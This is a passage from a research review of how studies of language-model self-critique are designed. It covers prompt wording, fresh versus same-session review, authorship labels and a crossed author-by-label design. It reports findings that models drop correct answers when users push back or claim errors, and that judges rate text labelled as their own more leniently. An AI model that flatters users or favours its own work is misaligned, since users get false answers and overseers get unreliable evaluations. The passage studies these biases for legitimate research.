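|---|---|---|---|
| Stated author | "Your answer" | "A student's answer" | More lenient, so it catches fewer errors |
| Conversation | Follow-up turn | Fresh conversation | Less checking, so it catches fewer errors |
| Earlier reasoning | Visible | Hidden | Unclear, since the reasoning may expose the mistake or make it more convincing |
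| Instruction | "Find the mistake" | "Is this correct?" | Catches more errors but rejects more right answers |
| Computation | One short review | Long reasoning or several reviews | Catches fewer errors |

If a study swaps the two conditions in any row, the effect reverses.

### Instructions that imply a mistake

A prompt that implies there is a mistake will tend to make a critic reject more answers, both right and wrong. If only the self-critique prompt does this, and the study scores only wrong answers, self-critique will look better than it is.

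In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested how such a prompt affects models' judgments of correct answers. They gave 13 models correct student solutions to 200 problems about trusses (frameworks of straight bars). The student claimed to know that the solution was wrong, said that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. Depending on the model, 1.6% to 50.0% of the responses rejected correct solutions to problems that the same model had solved. When the student submitted flawed solutions and asked only "Is my work correct?", the models caught at least 90.4% of the errors. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask this neutral question about correct solutions, so their results don't show how many the models would have rejected without the student's claims.

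Much shorter cues can matter too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) identifies the phrase "you previously evaluated incorrectly" as the reason models switched from right answers to wrong ones. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 abandoned a right answer when the critique left out that phrase. But the main test had only 20 right answers per model, so the true rate of abandoning them could still be as high as about 16%. Just asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 20% of its right answers.

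A prompt can also direct the critic towards one kind of mistake. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared three prompts for finding flaws in written reasoning. Listing the possible error types raised detection of missing steps by 48 percentage points over a generic prompt, without increasing false alarms. A prompt aimed at missing steps raised detection by another 11 points, but also raised false alarms on sound reasoning from 20% to 50%. If only one condition's prompt listed error types, that difference alone could produce a larger gap than most in the published comparisons.

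Adding the same cautious sentence to both prompts doesn't necessarily make them comparable. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested follow-up messages that suggested an answer. Telling the model to verify independently reduced adoption of the suggestion by 17.4 points on average, but it also made the model more sensitive to the rest of the wording. Stating the suggestion assertively raised adoption by 20.5 points without the instruction and by 40.2 points with it. The same instruction could therefore affect "your answer is X" and "a student suggested X" by different amounts.

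The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) is nearly neutral. It instructs the critic not to assume the answer is right or wrong, but it also describes the critic as "strict, skeptical, and meticulous". Since fully neutral wording may not exist, it is safer to use the whole prompt unchanged in both conditions and to include right answers, so that extra suspicion shows up as false rejections.

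### The same session or a fresh one

A critique in a follow-up turn comes after the original request, the answer, and sometimes the reasoning behind it. This longer context may itself reduce checking. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones in different contexts. With a long input in the context, 46% of the continuations finished the reasoning, compared with 21% in the ordinary context. They also contained fewer words such as "wait" and "but". A self-critique condition that uses a follow-up turn could miss more errors for this reason alone.

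*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the difference directly on the 30 Korean-language texts and programs described earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 and was the only reviewer. It reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews in total. The scores are percentages.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
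| Writing session, first review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Writing session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The text-only fresh review did significantly better than the second review in the writing session (p = 0.004) but not significantly better than the first (p = 0.26), so the experiment doesn't establish that a fresh session beats an ordinary follow-up request. An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over both. That claim relied on the first of the three runs, in which the fresh review led the first same-session review by 37.2% to 25.7%. In the second run, it trailed by 25.0% to 28.6%. Song later excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been model output. With that run included, the fresh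 review's advantage over the first same-session review would have been significant (p = 0.043).

The second same-session review was meant to control for the benefit of looking twice. According to Song's later paper on outside reviewers, the model was told that the first review might have missed something and that it should focus on parts it hadn't mentioned. A model that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already reported. If only the second review is scored, recall will fall even if the conversation history does no harm.

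A fairer comparison counts the errors that at least one of two reviews found. In the first run, the two same-session reviews found 53 of the 150 planted errors between them. Pairs of fresh reviews found between 45 and 64, depending on the runs. Of the errors that either a fresh or a same-session review found, both found 59.9% on average, about as much overlap as between repeated reviews of the same kind.

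The reviews also differed in language, with the model generally using Korean in the writing session and English in a fresh one. English may have helped its reasoning, but the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

The planted errors may also have made the writing session less harmful than usual, because they were added after the model had written the text and the session contained no reasoning that had led to them. When a model makes a mistake itself, the conversation may contain the assumption behind it. Seeing that assumption could lead the critic to repeat the mistake, or could make it easier to find. Researchers could separate the effect of the reasoning from that of a longer conversation by showing the same reasoning in a fresh session, or by keeping the follow-up turn and removing the reasoning.

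Extra reviews can create a gap as well. In the first run, one fresh review found 56 planted errors, and adding a second raised the total to 64. A cross-critique condition with two reviews would start about 5 points ahead of a self-critique condition with one. Even when the number of reviews is equal, the amount of computation may differ, because one model may reason for much longer in each review. Song matched the number of reviews but recorded token counts only for the Gemini reviewers.

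### Implicit and explicit labels

An authorship label can be explicit, such as a sentence saying "you wrote this", or implicit in the conversation, as when the answer appears in the model's own earlier turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared both kinds using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the task most relevant to critique, models wrote patches for problems in real software projects and rated how likely the patches were to be correct, on a scale that went up to 10. The projects' tests showed which patches worked. There were three main conditions:

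- **Same turn:** the model writes a patch and rates it in one response.
- **Previous turn:** the patch appears as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Baseline:** a new conversation begins with a user message that contains the patch and doesn't name its author.

Khullar and colleagues also varied the true author by placing patches from other models in the critic's earlier turn. In a separate test, they kept the baseline format but explicitly labeled the patch as written by the critic or by another model.

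AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. For GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition.

AUROC fell because GPT-5's ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of working ones. Adding one point to every rating wouldn't have changed AUROC, which, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on the share of patches that fail. Some of the difference between these rises could be a ceiling effect, since patches already near the top of the scale had less room to rise. The near-perfect baseline suggests that the failures were easy to recognise, so the drop could be larger or smaller for subtler bugs.

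When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. Khullar and colleagues conclude that tests on other models' code would miss the problem. However, this comparison changes the critic as well as the true author, and Claude may have been less sensitive to the format. Their table pairing every critic with every generator is better evidence. Moving a patch into the critic's earlier turn raised its rating most when the critic had written it, and often had little effect when another model had. The implicit label seems to affect ratings mainly when a model is judging its own text.

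Explicit authorship labels affected ratings less than the conversation format did. Whether the prompt named the critic, another model or nobody as the author, a model's average ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. But this test used ratings of security risk in code with deliberately introduced vulnerabilities, so the same may not hold for ratings of correctness.

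In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that explicit labels clearly affected quality ratings. They removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Each model made 30 selections of 20 items from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, first without labels.

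For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each combining one of its own selections with one by another model that it had rated almost equally. Because each judge had only 30 selections of its own, some appeared in more than one pair. The judge then rated every paired selection under both labels, one calling it "your own selection" and the other attributing it to "another language model". Half the labels were therefore false. The average ratings were:

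| True author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, with almost the same effect on both kinds of selection. Actual authorship changed ratings by only 0.02 points, but that is weak evidence about whether judges favour their own choices, because the pairs had nearly equal ratings from the start.

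Compared with unlabelled ratings, the average rating across the ten judges rose by 0.15 points with the "own" label and fell by 0.28 with the "other" label, so about two-thirds of the difference came from judges marking down work attributed to another model. The effect varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 rated selections labelled as its own 0.28 points higher and hardly changed its ratings of the others, while GPT-5.5 rated selections labelled as another model's 0.34 points lower and hardly changed its ratings of those labelled as its own.

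A researcher who names the author only in cross-critique may therefore make the critic harsher there. This is an inference from quality ratings, and labels may affect error detection differently. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by about 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12. Judging feasibility is arguably the closest of these tasks to looking for flaws.

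The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The difference of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and the difference of 0.20 points for research proposals is about 2% of the range from 1 to 10. Khullar and colleagues typically saw differences of at most 0.5 points, about 5% of their scale. Explicit labels probably have a modest effect that varies with the task. Where the text appears in the conversation can have a larger effect, at least when models rate their own code.

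### What hiding authorship leaves in place

The crossed design removes both kinds of label by using fresh conversations with no stated author. But a critic may still recognise its own style, and some forms of bias may not require recognition.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing just two words of an answer with synonyms made models significantly worse at recognising their own answers. In preference voting, it also made them more likely to vote against their own answer when that answer was the worse one. So models can respond to superficial features of their own writing even when nobody names the author. But recognition is often poor. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models that had to name which of ten models had written a text were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

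A critic could still favour text that is easy for it to predict, even without identifying the author. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain about the next token. Five models each read answers by all five to the same 20 prompts, and every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this was also true when the text appeared in the user's turn or without any conversation format. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) in models with about 70 billion. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether someone else had written the start of its response, its answer depended on a different internal mechanism. A critic that can't identify the author may therefore still process its own text differently.

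Lu and colleagues found that critics accepted more wrong answers when the text was more predictable to them. This makes a link between lower entropy and leniency plausible, but lower entropy alone doesn't show that a critic will be more lenient. The own-error effect that Jin and colleagues measured with hidden authorship could include both this familiarity and repeated mistakes.

Chae and colleagues had judges rate unlabelled story selections, which have no wording for a judge to recognise or find familiar. After adjusting for the judges' severity and the quality of each model's selections, they found that the eight judges that made meaningful distinctions rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher. With all ten judges, the estimate was 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44 when the effect could differ between judges. These results are compatible with wording being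 a major source of self-preference, but they don't rule out judges modestly preferring their own selections.

Researchers can reduce stylistic cues in critique experiments by having a separate model rewrite all the answers. Rewriting may correct an error or make it more obvious, so they would need to check that each mistake is still there and treat both conditions the same way.

### Crossing the true author with the stated author

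A two-by-two design measures the effect of a label instead of trying to remove it. The researchers collect wrong answers by the critic and by another model, then show the critic each answer in two separate conversations, once as its own and once as another model's. Everything else in the prompt stays the same. Suppose the false acceptance rates are:

| True author | "Your earlier answer" | "Another model's answer" |
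|---|---|---|
| The critic | 64% | 50% |
| Another model | 46% | 40% |

The label effect is the average difference between the columns, and the content effect is the average difference between the rows:

label effect = ½[(64 − 50) + (46 − 40)] = 10 points

content effect = ½[(64 − 46) + (50 − 40)] = 14 points

The interaction shows how much more the label matters for the critic's own answers:

interaction = (64 − 50) − (46 − 40) = 8 points

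An ordinary study with truthful labels would have only the 64% and 40% figures and report a self-other gap of 24 points. This gap is the sum of the label and content effects, and researchers could not separate the two from the study's data.

The content effect alone doesn't show that the critic has particular trouble detecting its own errors, because its wrong answers may also be harder for other models to detect. Measuring an own-error effect requires a crossed design. An interaction between label and content could mean that the critic doesn't believe the "own" label on unfamiliar text. Khullar and colleagues found such an interaction with implicit labels, while Chae and colleagues found almost none with explicit ones.

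An unlabelled condition would show which label changes the verdicts. If the critic accepts 50% of its own wrong answers without a label, the whole 14-point difference in the first row comes from the "own" label making it more lenient. If it accepts 64%, the difference comes from the "other" label making it stricter. The experiment should include right answers too. If the "own" label also makes the critic accept 10 points more of those, the critic has become more willing to accept everything, and its balanced accuracy hasn't changed.

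The interaction is the hardest of the three effects to measure. With 400 wrong answers from each author, and treating all verdicts as independent, the 95% interval would be about 5 to 15 points for the label effect and −2 to 18 for the interaction. The critic judges each answer under both labels, so pairing those verdicts in the analysis should narrow the intervals.
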